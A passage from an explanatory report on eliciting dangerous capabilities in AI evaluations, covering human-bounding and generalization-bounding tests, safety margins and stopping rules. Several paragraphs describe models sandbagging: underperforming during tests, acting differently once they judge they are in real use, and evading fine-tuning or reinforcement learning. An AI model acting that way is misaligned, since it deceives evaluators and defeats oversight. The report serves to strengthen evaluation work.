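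The final report should list every condition the testers tried, including those that didn't help, and state which scores come from development questions. AISI already has its researchers share negative results internally. METR adds a signed statement from the testers that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to make such an improvement. If publishing the examples would be dangerous, testers could give them to a trusted third party, as Carro and colleagues allow for registered plans.

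The wording of the conclusion also matters. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, notes that a model that spots errors planted in a laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. The 58% in the example supports a claim about answering multiple-choice biology questions with five examples in the prompt, but a claim about practical help in a laboratory would need other tests.

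### What people could do and what inputs could unlock

A developer usually wants an upper limit on how dangerous a model is, but a test shows only a lower limit on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what a developer needs to infer an upper limit from test results. The developer measures a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the people or model it cannot trust.

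In *human-bounding* elicitation, a team of testers takes the place of malicious users. The argument depends on how the testers compare with those users in labour and skill. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely number of lone terrorists and probably more skilled. Any such test should include few-shot prompting, because anyone with access to the model can use it. It should include fine-tuning when the malicious users could train the model, either through a service the developer offers or because they have the weights.

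*Generalization-bounding* elicitation addresses the possibility that something in real use will bring out behaviour the model did not show in the test, even if nobody intends it. For example, a model might sandbag during the evaluation and then use its full ability once it judges that it is in real use. As a stand-in for the real model, testers use a version they have prompted or trained to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could.

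A few-shot prompt that elicits the capability settles the question, but it is only one of a huge range of possible inputs, so if it fails, the developer needs further arguments that the model lacks the capability. A Redwood Research essay describes one such argument, based on prompting a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons why the model might underperform, argues that helpful-only training would have removed most of them, and gives separate evidence that the rest are unlikely. Sandbagging is the hardest to rule out, because a model could limit it to the few tasks that matter most. Redwood Research judged the models of the time incapable of such targeted sandbagging, but a developer would have to establish this again for each new model.

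If the developer cannot rule out sandbagging, it has to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself. This works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, because otherwise there is nothing to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. If the model sandbags only on one of the other five, the training will not correct it. Making the training tasks more like the test reduces this risk but makes it more likely that the training teaches the skill.

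Training on human demonstrations can also limit a model's score, because the model may do better with its own methods. Redwood cites a set of research-engineering tasks on which agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans might score lower than one left to its own methods. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit, but a model can defeat the training by never trying the approaches that would earn a high score.

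Few-shot prompting is essential for estimating what ordinary users could do, but it is only a quick first check on what deployment could unlock. Fine-tuning matters for both estimates, and the developer needs it for the second even if users will never be able to train the model.

### When to stop

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind see no clear boundary at which elicitation is complete. METR's working rule is that testers fix all spurious failures on the development tasks, then continue until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. Under METR's protocol, they have done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the result, even if one of a hundred untried ideas might work.

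The number five is arbitrary, and the sixth cause could matter more than the first five if they had been hiding it. But an outsider can check from the transcripts whether the testers followed a fixed rule, and it is harder to check whether they kept a promise of best effort.

Some capability may remain undiscovered under any rule. To allow for this, the developer can subtract a safety margin from the threshold or add one to the score. If the threshold is 60%, and the developer allows 8 points for future elicitation and about 7 for statistical uncertainty, a model would have to score about 45% or less on the 200 questions to go without safeguards. Harmless models that score slightly above that would then need safeguards too. The main objection is that nobody knows how large the allowance for future elicitation should be, since the measured effects of elicitation vary so widely.

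Google DeepMind's framework includes a margin of this kind, using alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with acknowledging that other actors may put more effort into elicitation than it does. They still gave it only 50% on their criterion for matching attackers' efforts, because it did not justify the claim that its elicitation was comprehensive enough.

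Developers can also repeat the test as methods improve, and AISI considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. Repeating the test lets developers measure the effect of new techniques instead of guessing it, but it is expensive. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and describes the elicitation as labour-intensive. If testers tune further after seeing the results, the tasks they used also no longer count as held-out. The main objection is that a new technique may spread between two tests. Redwood Research adds that repetition protects people only while the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can still restrict it.

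Matching the attacker's effort gives the most direct answer for a particular threat. This might cost a few salaries for the biology graduate with two weeks, but a developer may be unable to match the effort of a well-funded state. The comparison also relies on guesses about people the testers have never met, and it does not cover a model that acts on its own.

For a hosted model, these approaches can be combined. The developer matches the effort of the attackers it considers realistic, adds enough margin to last until the next test, and restricts the model if that test goes badly. METR once suggested a shortcut for clearly weak models. Under its scoring system, a model that can handle only tasks taking people less than an hour is unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. The best current models are probably well past that point, judging by AISI's cyber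 exercises, although AISI used different tasks and a different measure.

If the developer plans to publish the weights, the margin has to cover every elicitation method people will invent while the model remains useful to an attacker. No published measurement shows how large that margin should be.
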